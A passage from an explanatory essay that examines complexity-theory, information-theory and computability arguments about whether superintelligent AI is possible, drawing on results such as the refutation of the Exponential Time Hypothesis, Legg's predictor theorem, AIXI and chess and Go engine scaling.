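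The answer depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns a puzzle in which each pair of linked points has a rule matching the colour of one to the colour of the other, and the aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to tell instances where some colouring satisfies nearly all the rules from instances where every colouring breaks nearly all of them. OpenAI proved this in September 2026, in a paper that *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) cites as "The unique games theorem". According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the proof translates 3-SAT instances into colouring puzzles, and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, runs to 475 files. The theorem implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than about 87.8 per cent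 on Max-Cut unless P = NP.

Here an AI's proof supports Walsh. But the limit is again on what an algorithm can guarantee for every possible set of guests. On most actual guest lists, a heuristic may do much better than 87.8 per cent, and it may find the best division even if no one can prove it is the best.

For some problems the limits are more severe. If a travelling salesman's costs are arbitrary numbers instead of distances on a map, no fast algorithm can guarantee a route within even a thousand times the minimum cost, unless P = NP. The success with 1.9 million cities depended partly on the geometry of the Earth's surface.

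These theorems apply to people as well as to machines. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whose argument seems decisive. Aaronson argues that if P and NP differ, this limits all classical digital computers and plausibly human brains too, but implies nothing about the difference between them. Robots would not have to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity. They would "merely need to be smarter than us", with imperfect heuristics that are better than the imperfect ones evolution gave us.

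To conclude from complexity theory that ASI is impossible, a sceptic would therefore need to show that human heuristics are already close to the best feasible ones, and none of the theorems above implies this. Genewein and colleagues accept that complexity limits ASI, but point out that it is hard to predict from this whether an ASI could, for example, cure ageing.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

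Until October 2026, the sceptic could also appeal to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it, the hypothesis is that for some constant *c* greater than zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps, ignoring a factor that grows much more slowly. The 1985 algorithm corresponds to a *c* of about 0.69, and later algorithms had lowered the figure. Under the hypothesis, such improvements could never bring *c* arbitrarily close to zero. Refuting it required showing that for every positive *c*, however small, some algorithm takes at most 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps.

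Most experts believed the hypothesis. Gasarch recalls writing in unpublished notes two years earlier that he thought it was true. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds if not thousands of published results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it.

AI systems at two companies independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal research model found the core of its algorithm on October 16, with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens (fragments of text, typically shorter than a word). OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26. Both companies formalized their results in Lean. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the running time in OpenAI's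 Lean proof is slightly worse than the one in its paper but still refutes the hypothesis. Both algorithms count the variable settings that satisfy a formula, which is at least as hard as determining whether any exist.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's method works. Roughly, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the formula among many groups. Each group has a table with an entry for every setting of the variables it shares with other groups, and the entries record which settings satisfy its part of the formula.
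2. To count the solutions, it must multiply matching entries from all the tables and add up the products. Two entries match only if they agree about every shared variable, and checking every combination directly would take exponentially many steps.
3. It rewrites the tests for agreement as a sum of simpler terms, some with plus signs and some with minus signs. The total is exactly right, and each term is cheaper to calculate because the algorithm can choose the best order of work for it.
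4. It merges groups into larger ones and repeats the procedure on them.

Each round of merging squares the number of groups that the method can handle and divides the exponent in the running time by about √2. Starting from two groups, *r* rounds handle *K* = 2<sup>2<sup>*r*</sup></sup> groups and divide the exponent by about 2<sup>*r*/2</sup>, which equals √(log<sub>2</sub> *K*). This factor grows without limit as *K* increases, so the exponent eventually drops below *cn* for every positive *c*, and the hypothesis is false. But the factor grows so slowly that dividing the exponent by ten takes 2<sup>100</sup> groups, or more than 10<sup>30</sup>. For general formulas, the final running time is 2 to the power of a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*).

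People soon found simpler proofs. Fortnow recommends an exposition by Ryan O'Donnell, which appeared within days and gave up some speed for simplicity. In late November, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had written a self-contained 18-page proof. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas are their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore possible constructions.

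None of this helps anyone solve a 3-SAT problem in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider used the numbers in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the paper's algorithm does anything other than try every setting of the variables. The main version tries every setting on every input with fewer than 2<sup>10<sup>10</sup></sup> variables. The better version, in an appendix, does the same on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms, so no computer could store an input on which either version would save time.

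For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin lowered the size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones from 2<sup>33858</sup> clauses to about 2<sup>420</sup>, which is still far too large to matter in practice. For formulas in general, he calculates that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's could overtake the earlier ones below about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables, however carefully tuned, so a practical version would need a new idea.

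The theoretical gains do not extend to every hard problem either. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), they carry over to problems that a program can translate into 3-SAT without adding too many variables. One example is Independent Set, which asks for a large group of points in a network with no links between them. Problems whose solution must form a single connected piece seem to need about *n* log *n* variables, and the extra factor of log *n* cancels the gain. Fortnow notes that the travelling salesman problem does not benefit, and that the best algorithms for it still take roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps in the worst case.

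Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, proved more generally that if a program can write down and check a possible solution in *T* steps, searching through all possible solutions need not take time fully exponential in *T*. This still does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because writing down a route through *n* cities takes about *n* log *n* binary digits.

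The October results also left P versus NP open, and combinatorial explosion may be almost as bad as people thought. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2<sup>*n*<sup>0.99</sup></sup> steps, or in 2<sup>*n*<sup>*c*</sup></sup> steps for any other fixed *c* below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with this. Brunner and colleagues prove that many of the old results about other problems still hold under the hypothesis, with only slightly smaller exponents.

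A sceptic can fairly say that 3-SAT is still hard, but should be less confident about why. The case for the Exponential Time Hypothesis was mainly that people had failed to find a better algorithm, and machines then found one. Two similar assumptions were overturned in the same period. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Experts had thought that no algorithm could reduce the number of steps to a fixed power of *n* below 2, but Gasarch reports that Anthropic obtained one taking about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps. On a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent by itself would save less than 2 per cent of the work. Gasarch considers replacing the old assumption with a limit of *n*<sup>1.5</sup>, "at least until AI gives" a faster algorithm.

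The Satisfiability Hypothesis is also a conjecture, and much of the evidence for it is that nobody has found a better algorithm. This is reasonable evidence about the limits of human methods, but weaker evidence about the limits of methods an ASI might find, which the sceptic's argument depends on. But someone who believes in ASI cannot cite the October algorithms as a way around combinatorial explosion, because these algorithms do not solve any practical instance faster. Practical progress and worst-case bounds can improve separately, since people solved the travelling salesman problem for 85,900 cities without any improvement in its worst-case bound, and the bound for 3-SAT has improved greatly with no practical effect.

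### Whether a machine can learn to behave like a person

Sceptics have also used complexity theory to argue that engineers could never build human-like AI by training it on data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer who has examples of what people do in various situations. She must find a program of limited size that behaves as a person might in new situations, though it only has to do so somewhat more often than chance. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

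Van Rooij and colleagues proved that this task is intractable. They showed that a fast method for it would also solve an NP-hard problem, which is to distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than chance. So unless a standard conjecture about NP-hard problems is false, no feasible method always succeeds at the engineer's task. They concluded that AI systems built in the next few decades are extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

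Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He argued that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method works for every possible pattern of situations and responses, including patterns constructed to be hard to learn. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones. To repair the proof, one would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to determine which patterns count, and account for the fact that each learning method favours some patterns over others and may favour the kind people produce.

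Guerzhoy's objection seems correct. If the theorem's conclusion applied to all data, the same reasoning would show that no program could learn to recognise speech from recordings, but programs do this every day. His objection shows only that the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is easy to learn.

Even a repaired theorem would count against ASI only if an ASI had to be human-like. The definitions of ASI concern only results, and AlphaZero got its results without learning from people.

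## Theorems on what a program can learn, know and prove

AlphaZero learned without any human games, but most current AI systems learn from text and pictures that people made. Some sceptics conclude that such a system can only rearrange what people already know. This claim has a basis in a theorem from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. The same theory also has a measure based on computing time, which leads to a very different conclusion, and a theorem about how complex a good learner must be. Older theorems by Alan Turing and Kurt Gödel limit what any program can work out or prove.

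### The information in data

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because one line of code prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The first million digits of pi look just as random as the coin tosses, but a short program calculates them, so their complexity is low. Switching programming languages changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string.

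No program can calculate, for every string, the length K of the shortest program that prints it. *What AI Cannot Solve* explains that a program shorter than any found so far may still be running, and waiting longer does not always reveal whether it will ever print the string.

Suppose a program *f* turns *x* into a string *y*. One way to produce *y* is to run the shortest program for *x* and then run *f*, so K(*y*) is at most K(*x*) plus the length of *f*, plus a small constant. This limit holds however long *f* runs. By this measure, a computation without random choices never yields more information than its program and input contain.

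Claude Shannon's older theory of information has a similar theorem, the data processing inequality. If a system learns about some quantity only from one data set, processing the data cannot increase the information about that quantity. In Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?*, the computer engineer Eric Holloway argues from this that AI algorithms can only reduce the information in their data, so AI can improve only with more data and faster chips to process it. Since transistors cannot go on shrinking, he concludes that "unlimited self-improving AI is impossible".

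The inequality does limit an ASI. An ASI that had read everything written before 2010, and nothing since, could not work out how a particular coin landed in 2011. It would need new observations to answer that or any other question its data left open.

But Holloway's argument leaves out much of what people would call discovery. The product of two secret 300-digit primes contains all the information about them, because no other pair of primes gives the same product. By Shannon's measure, someone who factors the product learns nothing, although whole systems of encryption depend on the difficulty of doing it. By the same measure, mathematicians add nothing when they prove a theorem, since the axioms already implied it, and Johannes Kepler added nothing to Tycho Brahe's tables when he found in them that the planets move in ellipses. If the argument showed that machines cannot go beyond their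 data, it would also show that Kepler could not go beyond his.

### Logical depth

Chess shows what these measures miss. The rules take up about a page, and a short program that combined them with exhaustive search would play perfectly, given enough time. A book that gave the best move in each of 100,000 positions selected by a simple rule would take about 500,000 bits, since recording one of about 35 legal moves takes about 5 bits. If the rules and the search program fit into 10,000 bits, the book's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 10,000 bits. By this measure the book adds almost nothing to the rules, but it would still be useful to any grandmaster.

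In *Complexity in the Universe*, Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, recommends a measure that does reflect the difference. He calls it logical depth, and it is roughly the number of steps in the most plausible computation that could have produced an object. He defined it precisely in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be.

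A program that prints the chess book verbatim is fast, but it is about 490,000 bits longer than it needs to be. Explaining the book as the output of that program means accepting a coincidence as unlikely as 490,000 heads in a row. The book is therefore deep unless some program for perfect chess is both short and fast, and nobody has proved that no such program exists. Depth is hard to prove, and Bennett can say only that the second million digits of pi may be deep.

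Sequences of coin tosses and strings of zeros are both shallow, because a program close to the shortest possible prints each one quickly. That program is a list of the tosses in the first case and a simple loop in the second.

Bennett's slow growth law, which he proved, states that a fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, or can do so only with low probability if it uses chance. The law also applies to an ASI. Someone has to carry out the long computation behind a deep result, but only once, because copying a deep object is quick. In Bennett's example, a single bacterium in a flask of sterile nutrient makes the contents far more complex, and its millions of descendants add little to that. A language model that trains on a library similarly acquires the results of centuries of human thinking within months. To go deeper, it has to do more computing of its own, and nothing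 in the theory prevents this.

Depth is measured in computational steps, so a faster machine reaches a given depth sooner. This supports the view that speed alone could amount to superintelligence. In a year, a fast enough mind could produce results too deep for any person to reach in a lifetime, even if it started with no more algorithmic information than a person has. A sceptic can reply that depth measures how much computation an object takes to produce, not how useful it is. For example, a computer that spends a year calculating ever more distant digits of pi probably produces a deep result that has no use.

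### Sophistication and observers with limited time

Another measure, sophistication in its technical sense, separates the structure in a string from its random details. Moshe Koppel, in *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, describes it as a formal measure of the planning that went into a string. Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow later simplified the definition, which Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) restate in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*. The definition splits the description of a string into a general program and the data for it. The program must give an output for all possible data, and program and data together may be at most *c* bits longer than the shortest description of the string. The sophistication is the length of the shortest program that meets these conditions.

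For a record of coin tosses, the general program only has to print its data, so the sophistication is close to zero. A very long text of random but grammatical sentences, in a language with thousands of irregular verbs, would have higher sophistication because the program would have to contain the verbs.

Antunes and colleagues proved that sophistication and logical depth nearly coincide if one suitably converts running times into program lengths. They also found that sophistication is unstable, since for infinitely many strings a small change in *c* lowers it by at least three-quarters of the string's length.

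A more serious drawback for the question of ASI is that sophistication ignores running time. The chess book has low sophistication because the rules and an exhaustive search describe it completely, but that search would take aeons. A player with only minutes needs a much longer program that includes piece values, openings and many typical positions.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure for observers like this player. Among all the programs *P* that run within *T* steps, they choose the one that minimises

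|*P*| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*(*X*)].

Here |*P*| is the length of the program, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data *X* with the program's help. The length of the chosen program is the "epiplexity" of the data, which measures how much structure an observer with this much time can learn. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer.

By this measure, computation can create information. AlphaZero started from a small program and ended with megabytes of learned knowledge about chess. Finzi and colleagues also showed this with cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and a rule determines its next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify one. Finzi and colleagues ran three of them for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells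 and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned all there was to learn under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30. They kept improving under rule 54 and extracted far more structure. All three rules are equally short, so the length of a rule does not determine how much a model can learn from its output.

Finzi and colleagues also discuss whether a system that learns to predict people can go beyond them. In an example they borrow from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, the author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name at the end has to solve the case. In a small experiment on the same idea, a program generated sequences from a table of probabilities, and a model was given the table with some columns missing. To predict the sequences well, the model learned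 to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far, which the generating program never had to do.

So a predictor may need abilities that its source did not use. This doesn't mean that predicting human text requires superhuman ability at any particular task. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure is useful for a given task. In one of their tests, though, models that had to reconstruct chess games from the final position learned more structure than models that were given the moves first, and after further training they evaluated positions more accurately.

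*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether structure from pure computation helps with real data. Two neural networks started untrained. One wrote short programs, and the other learned to predict their output. The first network earned a reward when its programs taught the second something that built on what it had recently learned. Neither trained on any natural data, although the researchers used some to choose settings such as the learning rate. As the computing budget grew, the second network got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and melodies. Within 512 rounds, the first network had written programs for the Fibonacci numbers and other well-known kinds of sequence. Choosing programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average to produce the Fibonacci numbers.

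This is good evidence against the claim that a model can learn only what people put into its data. But the networks were tiny by current standards, with fewer than 25 million adjustable numbers, and Cowsik and colleagues accept that no such method can supply facts about a particular world, which is the part of Holloway's argument that still holds. Progress isn't automatic either. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that when language models kept training on problems they set themselves, the amount of learnable information fluctuated dramatically instead of rising steadily.

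### Why a powerful predictor must be complex

If so much structure can come from computation, one might hope for a short master algorithm, a few pages of code that could learn anything. Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no such algorithm exists. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, considered programs that read a sequence of bits one at a time and guess the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. His proof is short:

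1. Take any predictor, and write a program that runs it and always prints the opposite of its guess. The predictor is wrong about every bit of the resulting sequence.
2. This program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so the complexity of the sequence is at most slightly more than the predictor's.
3. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* would learn this one too, unless its complexity is more than *n*.
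4. Therefore the complexity of such a predictor must itself be at least about *n*.

Ten pages of code contain roughly 240,000 bits. By Legg's theorem, no program of that length can learn all sequences whose complexity is much greater than 240,000 bits, even with unlimited time and data.

A large trained system can avoid this limit because it isn't short. Its training program may be only a few pages long, but the finished network also contains information from its training data, which may be many terabytes in size. Legg proved that some predictors can learn every sequence up to complexity *n*, and that they need to be only slightly more complex than *n*. His theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a ceiling near human level.

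A large program can still have low Kolmogorov complexity. If AlphaZero's training used random numbers generated from a short seed, a short program could reproduce the finished network, so the network's complexity would be low too. Legg's theorem would then limit the network as tightly as it limits the short program. AlphaZero still played superhuman chess, because chess doesn't require the ability to learn every sequence.

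The sequences that no short predictor can learn are also almost impossible to compute. Legg showed that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th bit takes fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to compute. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits, each for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps, and follows the first one in a fixed order that agrees with the data. This predictor is useless in practice because it takes exponentially long to make a guess. Legg adds that his main theorem still holds if complexity includes computing time, so a predictor that is both fast and powerful must be complex.

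If a brain is a kind of computer, the theorem applies to people too. For each brain, there is a sequence, hardly more complex than the brain itself, that it would predict wrongly at every step.

### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score

A short recipe for universal prediction does exist if one drops the requirement that a computer can carry it out. Ray Solomonoff described one in the 1960s, and in 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that acts as well as predicts, which he called AIXI. At each moment AIXI does the following:

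1. It considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and discards those that disagree with what it has seen.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2<sup>−length</sup>, so that short explanations count for more.
3. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights, taking into account what it might learn and do later.

Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence. The score of an agent *π* is

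Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−K(*μ*)</sup> V<sub>*μ*</sub>(*π*),

where the sum covers every computable environment *μ*, and V<sub>*μ*</sub>(*π*) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent scores well if it does well in many environments, and simple environments count most. AIXI has the highest possible score, since it maximises this same weighted sum. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, treat universal AI of this kind as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

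AIXI can predict far better than people can. Suppose a short program stretches a 256-bit secret key into an endless stream of bits, as encryption programs do. A person without the key can do no better than guess. AIXI would make at most about as many mistakes as there are bits in the key and the program combined, and then predict the rest of the stream perfectly.

No practical machine could be expected to predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator. Finzi and colleagues proved that if such generators exist, their output is almost pure noise to any observer that runs in polynomial time. In that case, the gap between people and AIXI includes abilities that no feasible mind can have. Under one reasonable definition of intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score, the maximum is far above human level, but this doesn't establish how much of the distance a real machine could cover.

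No computer can run AIXI, because that would require determining which programs will eventually print something and which will run forever without printing anything. Hutter described a version that considers only programs of up to *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps. This version needs about *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps for every action. Even with programs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of code, 2<sup>*l*</sup> is roughly 10<sup>301</sup>. This is another combinatorial explosion, and a practical agent needs heuristics to avoid it.

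The score also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight. If a contrived language had a one-bit program for some dull environment, an agent that excelled only there would score as very intelligent. Comparisons between real agents therefore mean little without agreement on a natural choice of programming language.

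### The halting problem and Gödel's theorem

AIXI's difficulty with silent programs is an instance of the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. In the 1930s Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case:

1. Suppose that a program H always predicts correctly whether any given program will stop.
2. Write a program D that runs H on D itself and then does the opposite. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and otherwise D stops.
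3. H is wrong about D, so H does not exist.

A version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem follows from the fact that no program can solve the halting problem. If a set of axioms for arithmetic proves nothing false and a program can list its consequences, then the axioms leave some questions of the form "does this program ever stop?" unsettled. If they settled every such question, a computer could solve the halting problem by listing consequences until it reached the answer. Stronger axioms of this kind may settle a particular question but always leave others.

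An ASI that runs on a computer is subject to both theorems, and so are people if thinking is computation. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that thinking is not computation. They claimed that, given a consistent set of axioms, a human mathematician can see that Gödel's unprovable sentence is true, whereas a machine restricted to those axioms can never prove it. If they were right, people could do something that machines could not.

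However, the mathematician can infer that the sentence is true only if she knows that the axioms are consistent, and people don't judge consistency reliably. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell showed him a contradiction in them in 1902. A machine can also prove that if the axioms are consistent, the sentence is true. So Gödel's theorem gives neither the mathematician nor the machine an advantage.

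Legg derived a related limit on what engineers can verify. For any consistent set of axioms rich enough to describe predictors, there is a threshold of complexity. For any level above it, the axioms cannot prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. He estimates the threshold at only around 1,000 bits. Very powerful predictors exist, but nobody can find them by proving that they work, so he expects the development of very general ones to become mainly a matter of experiment. This is a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee about an ASI before switching it on, but much less of an obstacle to building one, since human brains evolved without any proof that they would work.

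### Wiedermann's argument

In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used computability theory to argue that growth in computing power will not lead to superintelligence. He had already proposed, in *Can Cognitive and Intelligent Systems Outperform Turing Machines?*, that cognitive systems might in principle compute more than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. His later argument went roughly as follows:

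1. Minds interact with the world and change in unpredictable ways, so no single fixed program describes them. Suitable models of such systems can solve problems that no Turing machine can.
2. These systems form an infinite hierarchy, and human-level intelligence lies within a class of problems called Σ<sub>2</sub>.
3. Σ<sub>2</sub> contains problems whose difficulty grows faster than any computable function.
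4. Therefore even exponential growth in computing power cannot solve these problems or reach superintelligence, which Wiedermann defines as any level above the human one.

Σ<sub>2</sub> contains the problems of determining whether there is some *x* that passes a mechanical test with every *y*. One of them is determining whether a given program has an input on which it runs forever. This is harder than the halting problem, and Wiedermann is right that no amount of ordinary computing power will solve every case.

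The weak point is the second premise, which gives only an upper bound on human intelligence. Σ<sub>2</sub> also contains every problem that a pocket calculator can solve, so placing people within it does not show that they can solve its hard problems. No human achievement could show this either, because people answer only finitely many questions, and for any finite list of questions there is a program that stores the right answers. Two minds can both lie within Σ<sub>2</sub> and still differ enormously in ability. To be an ASI by results, a machine has to outperform large groups of experts, which it can do without solving any uncomputable problem.

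The first premise does not give people an advantage over machines either. If interaction and unpredictable change gave minds powers beyond those of a Turing machine, machines that interact with the world and change unpredictably might gain the same powers. Wiedermann's earlier paper explicitly covers natural, artificial and hybrid systems.

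## Experiments with board games

Researchers can use board games to measure how much speed and better methods each contribute to good play. The number of possible move sequences grows exponentially with their length, every game has a clear result, and an experimenter can change how long a program computes without changing the program.

### Game trees and Elo ratings

Chess has about 10<sup>123</sup> lines of play. Go has roughly 10<sup>360</sup>, because a player chooses from about 250 moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns. A machine that examined 10<sup>18</sup> lines a second would need about 3 × 10<sup>97</sup> years to examine every line in chess. Many lines lead to the same position, so a program could save work by storing positions. But chess has more than 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions and Go about 10<sup>170</sup>, too many for any computer to store.

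Myhrvold argued that some mathematical problems are so complicated that computers will always struggle with them. Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that chess and Go are hard in this way, yet machines already play both better than people. The machines have not solved either game, but to win they only have to choose better moves than their opponents.

The Elo scale, which chess players use for their ratings, measures how much better. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

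1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>).

A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, a lead of 200 gives 76 per cent and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating does not show how far a player is from perfect play.

### What speed buys a chess engine

Chess engines do not need to examine every sequence of moves. Once an engine has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies. At best, this cuts the options from about 35 a turn to about 6 without changing the engine's choice of move. A millionfold increase in speed then lets the engine search nearly eight turns further ahead, instead of fewer than four. Modern engines also skip moves that merely look bad, and searching one more turn often takes them less than twice the work. The same increase in speed could therefore let them search twenty or more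 turns further ahead.

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, co-creator of the chess machine Belle, played versions of it against each other, varying how many turns ahead they looked. Looking five turns ahead instead of four added about 335 Elo points, but looking nine ahead instead of eight added only about 120. Later testers commonly found that doubling an engine's speed added 50 to 70 points. An engine rated 60 points above its opponent scores about 59 per cent on average.

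Doubling the speed of the best engines now raises their ratings by less than it used to, largely because they draw so many games. If the faster of two engines wins ten games in a hundred and draws the rest, it scores 55 per cent, a lead of only 35 Elo points. These smaller gains are weak evidence for a limit on intelligence. Most experts think perfect chess ends in a draw, so a better method would also gain few points once play is nearly perfect.

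The earlier gains also show why growth can matter even when strength rises only with the logarithm of computing power. A millionfold increase in computing power is about twenty doublings, which at 60 rating points each would add 1,200 points. The slower engine would then score about one point per thousand games against the faster one.

### How AlphaZero combines judgement and search

DeepMind's AlphaZero searches a tree of future moves under the guidance of a neural network, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains. The procedure is roughly this:

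1. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move, which reflects how promising the move is, and an estimate of the game's result.
2. The program follows a path down the tree from the current position. At each step it picks the move *a* with the highest value of *Q*(*a*) + *c* *P*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)). Here *Q* is the average estimate the move has led to so far, *P* is the network's probability, *n* is how often the search has tried the move, *N* is the total number of tries from that position and *c* is a constant. The second term favours promising moves that the search has neglected.
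3. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages of all the moves that led there.
4. After hundreds of such visits, the program generally plays the move it has tried most often.
5. After each game against itself, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result.

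*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) explains why a network can improve by learning from its own search. The network plays better with search than without it, so it always has a stronger player to learn from, even when it starts with random moves. The program's own search produces the estimates that Lighthill expected people to supply.

### Trading search for judgement

In 2018 DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, then a leading conventional engine. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of about 50 Elo points. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. However, AlphaZero did far more calculation on each position, and its specialised chips performed more arithmetic in total. The match showed that better evaluation can make up for examining far fewer positions,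 but not that it requires less computing.

An earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero, had an Elo rating of 5,185 in 2017. Its network alone, playing without looking ahead, was rated 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Even so, the network was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion 5–0 two years before.

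In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters to play chess without searching through future moves. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. But it had learned from about 15 billion evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish, which had done the searching in advance.

Jones measured how much training can substitute for search in Hex, where two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then let some of the 9×9 networks examine between 1 and 512 positions per move. With ten times as much computing in training, a program needed only about one-fifteenth as much during play for the same strength of play, down to the limit of one position per move. For any one network, extra search helped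 a little at first, then a great deal, then little again. A poorly trained program can therefore make up for some of its weakness by searching more, but with diminishing returns.

Once the programs had begun to improve, ten times as much training added about 500 Elo points on every size of board. A player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two games in three. Jones points out that the odds would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number won. The improvement was smooth, without the sudden jump in strength that might have meant a program had found some key insight. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* cites similar results for the games Connect Four and Pentago.

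Hex also shows that the size of a game tree can be a poor guide to how hard it is to play well. Two players could fill a 9×9 board in about 10<sup>121</sup> different orders, not far short of the number of lines in chess. Jones's program learned to play almost perfectly on that board in under three hours on one graphics card. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 multiplies the number of orders by more than 10<sup>31</sup>, but the training needed for perfect play by only about seven. The training needed still grows exponentially, and if that continued beyond the boards Jones tested, perfect play on a 19×19 board would take about 280 million times as much training as on a 9×9 board.

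### How far ahead the machines are

The strongest chess engines now combine fast search with a learned evaluation of positions. In 2020 Stockfish's developers gave it a neural network small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor, and they later removed its handwritten evaluation rules. Stockfish has since won most of the leading computer championships, often ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method. Both are much stronger than the programs of 2018. Computer rating lists put the best engines above 3,600, while the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, reached in 2014. The two scales may not match exactly, because engines and grandmasters rarely play each other now, but the gap is large enough to show that the engines are stronger.

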